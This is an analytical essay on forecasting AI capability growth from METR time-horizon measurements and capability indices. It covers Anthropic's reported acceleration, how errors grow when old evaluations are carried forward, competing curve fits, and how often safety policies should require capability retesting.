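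The argument for a steady pace was reasonable in the spring. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its earlier leading models and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above that line, well within the error. The slope would have been different depending on whether Anthropic counted Mythos Preview.

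Almost all the unreleased models that METR saw are very recent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The only other unreleased model it mentions dates from 2022.

This affects the slope because an unreleased model has no release date, so an analyst has to give it another date, such as the end of its training. If the older models keep their release dates, the newest points move to the left and the line becomes steeper, even if the company's progress hasn't sped up. If Anthropic usually finishes training three months before release, this difference in dating would add about 3.4 points at the end of the line, at a rate of 13.6 points a year. A doubling of pace over a year adds about 12 to 14 points, so the dating error could account for perhaps only a quarter of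 the acceleration.

Changes in release habits can also distort a public trend. If a developer starts releasing models sooner after training, the trend steepens for a while, even though its internal models are improving at the same rate as before. If the developer starts holding models back, the trend flattens.

### Speeding up or catching up

Anthropic's models may have improved faster because AI development as a whole sped up, or because the company was catching up with its rivals. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record was catching up. As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare Anthropic's best public model with the best public model from any developer at the release of Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

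| | Anthropic's best | Best from any developer |
|---|---|---|
| ECI on 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.5 |
| ECI on 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 150.0 |
| ECI on 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Points a year, February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | 15 |
| Points a year, September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 | 18 |
| Change in pace | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

Anthropic led at the start, was 3 points behind by September 2025, and led again by June 2026, which lowered its earlier growth rate and raised its later one. Its rate rose by a factor of 1.7, but the rate for the frontier as a whole rose by a factor of only 1.2. On these figures, Naam is right about the public record.

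The calculation is crude because it uses only three dates, and each recent score has a margin of error of about two or three points, which is as large as the gap Anthropic closed. It also stops in June 2026, before any of the three unreleased models finished training. Those models are the best evidence that Anthropic kept accelerating after it caught up. METR would need comparable access to unreleased models at OpenAI and Google to find out whether the whole frontier did the same.

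METR raises the related possibility that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, lists this among the reasons METR might have overestimated the acceleration. The figure of 1.9 is the ratio of the recent growth rate to the earlier one, so a low earlier rate inflates it. If Anthropic had kept pace with the frontier before October 2025, its earlier rate would have been about 15% higher and the ratio about 1.65, which is still a clear acceleration. This adjustment overlaps with the one for catching up, so applying both would correct twice for Anthropic having fallen behind.

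METR also lists reasons its figure might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Anthropic's progress therefore most likely did accelerate, though probably by less than the 1.9 figure, part of which reflects its change of position. There is only weak evidence that the public frontier sped up by nearly as much. For estimating what the best public models can do, 14 or 15 points a year remains a better central rate than twice that, but the METR study is a reason to include a second estimate with a faster rate.

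### What caused the growth

These lines don't show what caused the growth, because their horizontal axis shows only dates. Epoch AI points out that when the trend steepened in 2024, developers began to use more computing power while models were answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), and built reasoning models. The dates alone don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

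At Anthropic, METR had much more to work with than release dates, but it still found the causes of the acceleration hard to separate. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI in research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data or experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But if Imas and Garicano are right, METR's 80% estimate is probably too high.

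Estimates by Anthropic's staff don't settle the question. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. If researchers really worked 12 times as fast and the company's models improved only twice as fast, most of the benefit would have to be lost somewhere else. Earlier in the year, Todd thought that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain Mythos (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

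Anthropic's redactions to METR's roughly 100-page report include details of what was driving the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that these details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence, so readers know where they are relying on its judgment.

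Whether a growth rate will last depends on what is causing it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning and can't keep doing so once that share is large. If the main cause is instead AI's contribution to research, growth could get even faster. Both explanations fit the same straight line up to today. It would take several more model releases to tell them apart, and by then anyone who had kept using the old rate would have been wrong for months.

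## How the error grows with the age of the evidence

A small error in the growth rate has little effect on an estimate that spans two months but a large effect on one that spans two years. An error in the anchor has the same effect however old the evidence is. A reader who knows roughly how large both errors are can work out how wide a range to put around an estimate.

This example uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, to estimate the 50% time horizon of the best public model on 4 December 2026, when the evidence is 375 days old. In January 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023, the estimate for 4 December is 39 hours.

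### Adding up the errors

Errors in a carried-forward estimate multiply. If the anchor is twice too high, so is the estimate. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and with base 2 the unit is one doubling:

log₂(estimate) = log₂(anchor) + rate × age

The rate is in doublings per day, so it equals 1 divided by the doubling time in days. The estimate can be wrong because the anchor is wrong, the rate is wrong, or the new model happens to be above or below the trend. An error in the rate adds up daily, so its effect is the error multiplied by the age of the evidence.

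The usual measure of how far an error tends to stray is its variance, the average of its square. Variances of unrelated errors add up, and multiplying an error by the age multiplies its variance by the age squared. That gives:

variance of the estimate = anchor variance + age² × variance of the rate + variance of single models around the trend

The standard deviation is the square root of the total. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of its center, so the standard deviation is the width of a published 95% interval divided by 3.92.

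The anchor's interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings, so the standard deviation is 0.54 doublings. The interval extends a little further above the estimate than below it, so a symmetric range slightly understates the chance of a high value.

METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 0.0093 to 0.0062 doublings per day. The standard deviation of the rate is therefore 0.0008 doublings per day, which adds up to 0.30 doublings over 375 days.

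The scatter of individual models is harder to estimate. Five leading models released between February 2025 and February 2026 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) deviate from a line with a 131-day doubling time by a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.45 doublings, depending on which published value is used for Opus 4.6. With only five models, 0.4 is a working figure. At that scatter, a typical leading model is about a third above the line or a quarter below it.

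After 375 days, the three variances are 0.29 for the anchor, 0.09 for the rate and 0.16 for the scatter. They add up to 0.54, so the standard deviation is 0.73 doublings and the 95% range is a factor of 2.7 in each direction. For the estimate of 39 hours, that range is 14 to 105 hours.

Combining the worst cases instead gives a much wider range, from 11 hours (the lowest anchor with METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days) to 225 hours (the highest anchor with its fastest, 89 days). Both errors would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end, which seldom happens if they are unrelated.

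The table shows how the range widens with age. The middle column uses METR's interval for the rate since 2023. The last column instead treats the spread between METR's slowest and fastest published doubling times as the 95% range, which doubles the standard deviation of the rate.

| Age of the evidence | 95% range, METR's interval for the rate | 95% range, spread between fitting periods |
|---|---|---|
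| 0 days | ×/÷ 2.5 | ×/÷ 2.5 |
| 73 days | ×/÷ 2.5 | ×/÷ 2.5 |
| 180 days | ×/÷ 2.5 | ×/÷ 2.7 |
| 375 days | ×/÷ 2.7 | ×/÷ 3.4 |
| 2 years | ×/÷ 3.3 | ×/÷ 6.1 |
| 3 years | ×/÷ 4.5 | ×/÷ 12 |

The range hardly grows in the first six months, because nearly all of its width comes from the anchor and the scatter. After two or three years, its width depends mostly on how much the reader trusts the growth rate.

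### Why the range has to cover a single model

Leaving out the scatter would narrow the range for December from 14–105 hours to 17–89 hours. The narrower range estimates only where the trend line is on 4 December. A reader who wants to know about a particular model, or about the next figure METR publishes, needs a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain a future measurement with a stated probability.

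The difference matters more as data accumulate. With hundreds of models, an analyst could locate the line almost exactly, and the interval around it would become very narrow, but the next model would still fall above or below the line by the usual amount.

Strictly, the scatter should count twice, because the estimate starts from Opus 4.5, which is itself some distance from the trend. That would raise the factor at 375 days from 2.7 to 3.1. The example counts the scatter once because part of the 0.4 is random measurement error, which the interval around the anchor already covers.

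The scatter between models (0.4) is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's measurement (0.54). If the errors were independent, we would expect the scatter to be at least as large as the error in one measurement. With five models this could be chance, but more likely the models share much of the error because they all attempt the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to suit machines raises every model's horizon.

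Shared error largely cancels in a forecast of what METR would measure on the same tasks, because the new model's score would be too high by the same factor as the older models' scores. The full error remains in a forecast of how the new model would perform on other software work of the same length.

### When the anchor also shaped the trend

The formula adds the variances, which treats the errors in the anchor and the rate as uncorrelated. But the anchor, Opus 4.5, was also the newest model METR used to fit the 131-day doubling time. If luck raised its measured horizon, it also made the fitted line steeper, so the estimate starts too high and grows too fast.

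Statisticians call this tendency of two errors to move together covariance, and it adds another term to the formula:

+ 2 × age × covariance of anchor and rate

How much the error grows depends on how much a single point can change the line's slope. Suppose an analyst fits a line to eleven models spaced evenly from March 2023 to November 2025. If the last model's horizon is one doubling too high, the slope rises by about 0.00046 doublings per day. Over the next 375 days that adds 0.17 doublings, so an estimate extrapolated from that horizon is 1.17 doublings too high.

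In the example, the extra term raises the factor from 2.7 to at most 3.0. The real increase is probably smaller, because an error that all the models share moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

The covariance can also be negative. If an anchor from the start of the fitting period is too high, it flattens the fitted line, and the slower growth partly offsets the high start. The covariance is zero for an anchor in the middle of the period and for one that wasn't used in the fit, such as a medical study's result carried forward at a growth rate estimated from other data.

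### The example against later results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The table extrapolates the 320-minute figure to both dates and to 4 December, using METR's doubling times from fits starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024.

| Doubling time | 5 February 2026 (73 days) | 3 September 2026 (283 days) | 4 December 2026 (375 days) |
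|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.9 hours | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours | 24 hours | 39 hours |
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 48 hours | 100 hours |
| Measured | 11 hours 59 minutes | about a work week | |

All three estimates for February were too low. The middle one missed by a factor of 1.5, well within the factor of 2.5 that the formula allows at that age. The measurement isn't enough to conclude that even the 89-day doubling time was too slow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes when only the private tasks count. Opus 4.5's time horizon should change by only 5 to 10% under the same restriction, as most models' did, so the middle estimate would then have been slightly too high.

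The evidence for September is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, it is 1.7 times the formula's middle estimate of 24 hours for September, when Astra was released, and close to the middle estimate for December. On that reading, the September estimate was again too low, but 40 hours is within the formula's range of 9 to 62 hours for that month.

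Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in 283 days would require a doubling time of 97 days. The gap could also come from the tasks, since Kinniment and colleagues used a new set to get the 40-hour figure. When METR last changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The same percentage rise for Opus 4.5 would have moved the September estimate from 24 hours to 37 with no change in the growth rate.

Benjamin Todd converted Anthropic's own capability index into a time horizon and, as Naam reports, got 30 to 40 hours for today's best models. That also agrees with the estimate of 39 hours for December, but Todd calculated it from other scores, and nobody had timed those models on tasks that long. Of the three estimates for December, 100 hours looks the least likely, though the evidence against it is a news report and Todd's conversion.

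### When the growth rate becomes the larger problem

The rate contributes as much error as the anchor when the age in days times 0.0008 equals 0.54, which happens at about 670 days, or 22 months. If the spread between METR's fitting periods is used as the 95% range for the rate, the two errors are equal at about 340 days, or 11 months. These ages are calculated from METR's published intervals, and METR has not reported them.

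Neither version is clearly right. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is calculated for a fixed starting year, so it is too narrow for someone who doesn't know which starting year to trust. But the fits from 2019 and 2024 are not random draws from a range of possible rates, so calling their spread a 95% range is a judgement. For Opus 4.5, the crossover is between one and two years.

For evidence less than a year old, a better anchor improves the estimate more than a better growth rate. Before METR's January update, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so an estimate carried forward 375 days would have been uncertain by a factor of 4.1. The update's larger set of tasks reduced that factor to 2.7. Knowing the growth rate exactly but keeping the old anchor would have reduced it only to 3.8.

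The rate matters more when the evidence is much older. In the medical audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters, or about 640 days, before publication. At that age, the rate matters about as much as the anchor, or considerably more if the wider range is right. A newer anchor helps most when the evidence is this old, because halving the age cuts the variance due to the rate by three quarters.

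Uncertainty about the growth rate also becomes the main source of error sooner when the original measurement is precise. A study with thousands of test questions might measure a model's score to within a few per cent, in which case the growth rate accounts for most of the error almost from the first month.

### Anchors that moved

The interval around an anchor is meant to show how far the anchor might move. Since January, several corrections and re-analyses have shown what can move an anchor, including some causes that the interval never accounted for.

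Until March 2026, the program that fits METR's success curves penalized steep curves, which METR describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

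The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates that correction. With the full 20% cut, the anchor would be 256 minutes and the estimate for December would be 31 hours. The trend would also be slightly flatter, because the correction mainly lowered the figures for the newest models.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 changed more. Joel Becker of METR recalled it as about 14.5 hours in an interview that Lee quotes, and the corrected figure is just under 12. Becker added that one task more or less could have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the corrected figure, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings. An estimate based on Opus 4.6 would therefore have a 95% range of a factor of 3.6 in each direction on the day the model was released, before accounting for any growth or scatter.

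So the newest anchor isn't always the best. On 4 December, at an age of 302 days, Opus 4.6 would have a range of a factor of 4.2, compared with 2.7 for the older Opus 4.5. A reader could average the estimates from several anchors, giving less weight to the less certain ones, but shared errors would limit the gain.

Failures on easy tasks caused some of the movement. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should almost never fail a task that takes a person a few minutes, but real models occasionally do. Those failures flatten the curve, which pushes its far end outwards. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

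Errors in the human times also push recent horizons upwards. Where METR had no successful timed attempt at a task, staff estimated its length, and about 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task moves it up the list. To correct for this, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns that the method is very uncertain and that the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%.

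By contrast, a later re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, dated 29 November 2026, raised horizons by 28 to 47% by including failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler points out that METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finished.

Treating the human times as uncertain also widened the models' intervals by 14%, which raises the factor at 375 days in the example from 2.7 to 2.9. The factor of 2.3 from a systematic error in the human times is more serious, because on its own it could change the 39-hour estimate to anything from 17 to 89 hours. A 10% change in the doubling time, which is more than any variation produced, would change the estimate to 32 or 48 hours.

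This supports the finding that anchors are the weaker part of a one-year estimate, although ErnestScribbler names one bias that could also affect the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. Because only recent models solve many of these tasks, recent horizons would be too low and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

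A rough calculation suggests the effect would be modest. The horizon doubled about every 151 days between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 50% longer than estimated and GPT-4's estimate were correct, the doubling time would be 139 days, or 8% shorter.

The re-analysis is one person's forum post, with code written almost entirely by AI, so its exact percentages call for some caution, but its main result agrees with what METR found on its own data. The two analyses differ on the direction of the error in recent horizons, so someone using Opus 4.5 as an anchor today has no good reason to shift the estimate up or down, and it is more sensible to widen the range.

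### When the rate changes along the way

The formula assumes that the growth rate is fixed but not known exactly. If the rate instead changes a little at random every month, and the changes accumulate, the error grows faster. The variance from these changes grows with the cube of the age, so doubling the age multiplies it by eight instead of four. A range based on a fixed rate is therefore most likely to be too narrow for the oldest evidence.

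The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a change of this kind. It dates from October 2025, so it covers the whole period since the Opus 4.5 anchor. If the public frontier had sped up as much, the doubling time would have fallen from 131 days to 69, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra at release would be 92 hours instead of 24. The reported value, a work week, is less than half of 92 hours. A 1.3-fold speed-up, the bottom of METR's plausible range, gives 37 hours, which is much closer to the reported value. That value is one data point on a new set of tasks, but it agrees with the public index scores, which rose only slightly faster than before.

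METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress in the following 12 months, according to Infobae. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

A range based on the growth rate alone can fail badly, as an estimate from a less established measure shows. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. It estimated a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691. Across that range of doubling times, the time horizon could multiply by 1.4 to 4.5 in one year and by 3 to 94 in three. Leaving out one old model, GPT-3.5, made the estimated doubling time much longer.

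The median forecast, based on data through April 2026, was that no-CoT time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested Astra on the same tasks and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra therefore passed the 2028 figure within months of the forecast's last data.

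The wide interval for the rate would not have covered this. Working backwards from 7 minutes at the start of 2028 puts the trend at a little over 2 minutes in April 2026. Even with the fastest doubling time, 167 days, it would have reached only about 4 minutes by the time Astra came out. Either Astra was far above the trend because individual models scatter around it, or the trend had become steeper. Astra's horizon is a rough figure because the model solved nearly everything in the set, but even the bottom of its range is twice what the fastest rate allowed.

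The formula also assumes that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves that match METR's past data equally well but then diverge, and the formula has no term for the error from assuming the wrong curve.

### How long a test can stand in for a retest

Developers and regulators face the same problem when they decide how often to test a model for dangerous capabilities. If they require new tests every six months, they assume that each result stays accurate enough for that long.

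The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. The version from October 2024 kept the factor of four but allowed six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation to build up between full assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these intervals are examples of how a developer has set the rule, not its current commitments.

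In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to updating the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

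The table shows how much the time horizon of the best models grows over such intervals. The last column gives the safety margin, which is how far below a danger threshold a model must score to keep the chance that a successor exceeds the threshold by the next test at one in twenty. This column uses the 131-day doubling time and the same errors as the Opus 4.5 example.

| Time between tests | Growth, doubling in 196 days | Growth, doubling in 131 days | Growth, doubling in 89 days | Safety margin needed |
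|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times | 16 times |

Suppose a developer wants stronger protections in place before any model reaches a horizon of 40 hours. If it tests every six months, it would have to act once a model scores about 7 hours. Testing every three months raises that threshold to 11 hours. Testing even more often helps less and less, because measurement error and scatter alone require a margin of about 2.1, even for a model tested today.

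These figures describe growth from one leading model to the next, while the calendar limits in the two companies' rules mostly concern improvements to an existing model. Better tools, prompts and fine-tuning account for only part of the trend across models, so a single model should improve more slowly than the table shows. It is unclear how much more slowly, because release dates don't show how much of the trend comes from these improvements.

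A limit stated in computing power must also be converted into time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate used here only for illustration, a fourfold increase would take 220 days and a sixfold increase 284 days. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow 3.2 times over the first period and 4.5 times over the second. Faster compute growth would trigger tests sooner.

Triggering tests sooner is an advantage over a fixed calendar if effective compute accounts for whatever is driving progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A limit on raw computing power would therefore have triggered tests no more often than before, while the models improved nearly twice as much between tests. A limit on effective compute would have worked better if Anthropic had measured the gains from its research correctly and in time.

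Anthropic's 2023 policy paired its fourfold testing interval with a safety buffer. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Effective compute could grow by a factor of four before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 to cover every error in the test itself. Effective compute and time horizons are different scales, so the factors don't convert directly, but the measurement error in the Opus 4.5 example is large enough to suggest that 1.5 was a small margin.

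Calendar rules also allow more growth between tests when progress speeds up. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber-attack tasks, which allows 1.7-fold growth in a six-month interval. Its revised estimate of 4.7 months allows 2.4-fold growth in the same interval. A developer could avoid this by setting a limit on growth and recalculating the interval whenever the measured rate changes. If the limit were one doubling, it would retest every 131 days at the middle rate and every 89 days at the fast one.

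Such a schedule is feasible for tests that already exist. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Creating new tasks takes much longer and costs more. Lee calculates that timing a single person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, assuming it could find a programmer willing to spend a month on it. A developer that retests every three months with tasks that have become too easy for its models will get recent results with very wide confidence intervals.

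Outside testers also need access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that company policy currently decides what access organisations such as METR get, and that Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR access to its offices and research staff on terms close to an employee's. If that access includes models still in training, METR could test them directly instead of relying on results from the last released model.

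## Different curves and scales fitted to the same data

Assuming the wrong curve hardly matters when the evidence is a few months old, but it can be the largest source of error when the evidence is two or three years old.

### Four curves with the same past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) re-analyses METR's results with item response theory, the statistical method used for many school exams. Moss estimates everything together, whereas METR fits the horizons first and the trend afterwards. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, so if ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

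Moss then fitted four paths for ability over time. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with automated coding.

| Path of ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential, doubling about every 4.3 months | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
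| Power law | Can be slower or faster, and came out faster | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | S-shaped, with a ceiling | Almost never | Not reached |

To compare the curves, Moss estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fit. Each curve's score is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to the actual results. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treated as a tie. Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed beforehand.

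Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these curves probably wouldn't fit the early years. Moss refitted them to all the models, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But none of the smooth curves fit the early models well, because the trend has a visible kink.

The next table uses the crossing dates to estimate roughly how fast the curves separate. It assumes that the linear and quadratic curves meet in February 2026, when Moss posted the analysis, and then pass through the average dates above.

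| Time after February 2026 | Growth, linear path | Growth, quadratic path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 3.6 times | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 6.7 times | 15 times | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 45 times | 300 times | 7 |
| 3 years | 310 times | 9,000 times | 30 |

In the Opus 4.5 example, the anchor and the scatter between models already gave a range of a factor of 2.5 in each direction, so a further factor of 1.2 or 1.4 makes little difference. After a year, the choice of curve changes the estimate by a factor of two, so a reader who thinks growth may be accelerating should raise the top of the range. After three years, the estimate depends mostly on which curve the reader chose.

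### S-curves and the models that came next

An S-shaped curve can pass for an exponential for a long time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the usual equation:

growth of A = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The second term slows growth, and it is tiny while A is far below K. Growth is 1% slower than exponential when A is at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% slower when A is at half the ceiling.

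This makes a slowdown hard to predict. If the time horizon followed such a curve and began by doubling every 131 days, its current doubling time would stay within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days until the horizon reached nearly a fifth of its ceiling. It would reach half the ceiling about nine months later.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They claimed that growth had already stopped accelerating, with the turning point on 6 June 2025. The S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes (mean squared error 27), compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (mean squared error 340).

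That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose its three parameters to minimise error in minutes, while METR's two-parameter line minimises error in logarithms. When error is measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds more than ten times as much squared error as a 100% error on a 5-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

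Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model that tries to explain the trend. In it, the horizon depends on a base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. While both grow exponentially, their growth rates add up. Once one flattens, only the other keeps the horizon rising, and when both have flattened, progress stops unless developers find something new. The fit put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues say continued exponential growth is also plausible and that their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

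New models soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the same tasks, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest model in the fit. METR reports that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% when the tasks changed, so its horizon on the old tasks was about 4 hours 50 minutes.

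Claude Opus 4.6 later had a horizon of 12 hours on the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon was also longer on those tasks, so the equivalent ceiling would be about seven hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, so that model alone doesn't show whether the ceiling has been passed. However, the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is a work week, which is far above both the original ceiling and the adjusted one.

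The two-part model is harder to rule out because its projections stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026. A line that doubles every 200 days from GPT-5's original figure reaches only about seven hours by that date. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours is roughly right, both projections were too low. The later version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still states in its abstract that the turning point has passed.

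*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, starting with the simple S-curve and then yearly predictions that solar power was about to level off. The post accepts that every exponential ends, but when nobody understands the cause of a trend, it proposes assuming by default that the trend will continue for about as long as it has since it last changed. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

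The answer depends on the starting date, though. Epoch AI found that growth sped up in 2024, so by the post's own rule the count should restart there. The chance of another change within two years, either a speedup or a slowdown, is then about 50%. Most estimates carried forward from older evaluations span about a year. Over that period a constant rate is still the best single guess, but it is less reliable than a trend going back to 2019 would suggest.

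### When longer tasks aren't harder

All these curves use human time to measure difficulty. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen tested that step on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Their baseline is METR's success curve written with logarithms, with the same β for every model:

log-odds of success = ability − β × log₂(human time)

They replaced log₂(human time) with a spline of it, a chain of cubic curves joined smoothly at fixed points, which can bend where the data bend. They constrained the spline never to fall. All the models share one spline, which shows how difficulty for AI rises with task length. It is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

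Where difficulty rises slowly with task length, a steady rise in ability produces a shorter doubling time. Going from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks takes almost four doublings, or about sixteen months if each doubling usually takes four. But if difficulty rises only a fifth as fast as usual over that range (a figure chosen for illustration), the same steady progress covers it in about three months. The chart would then show a burst of growth, although the models had kept improving at the same rate.

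The spline also predicted better than the straight line. Fithian and Nguyen divided the tasks into 79 families and held back a fifth of the families at a time to test the fits. Both of their new fits were more accurate than the straight-line fit on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same, so an estimate that starts from GPT-5 hardly changes.

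Another result explains why METR's chart looks so straight despite the flat stretch. The spline fit gives each model an ability score as well as a horizon. Fithian and Nguyen's rescaled ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons do. METR's "8 minutes" for a model from the GPT-4 era is therefore better read as an ability score labelled in minutes than as the length of task the model could do half the time. Readers can still use it to extrapolate on METR's chart.

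Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, since their fit doesn't use release dates. They warn that for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the data stop, difficulty could flatten again or climb steeply. If it flattens, horizons of several weeks would arrive sooner than a constant doubling time predicts.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which matters most for the 80% horizon. Moss calculated this horizon in two ways for what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. It was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a random task of a given length, because the hard ones lower the success rate. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

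Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes hard and easy tasks of each length, so it should be close to the second definition. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had used the first. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also used the second definition but got horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

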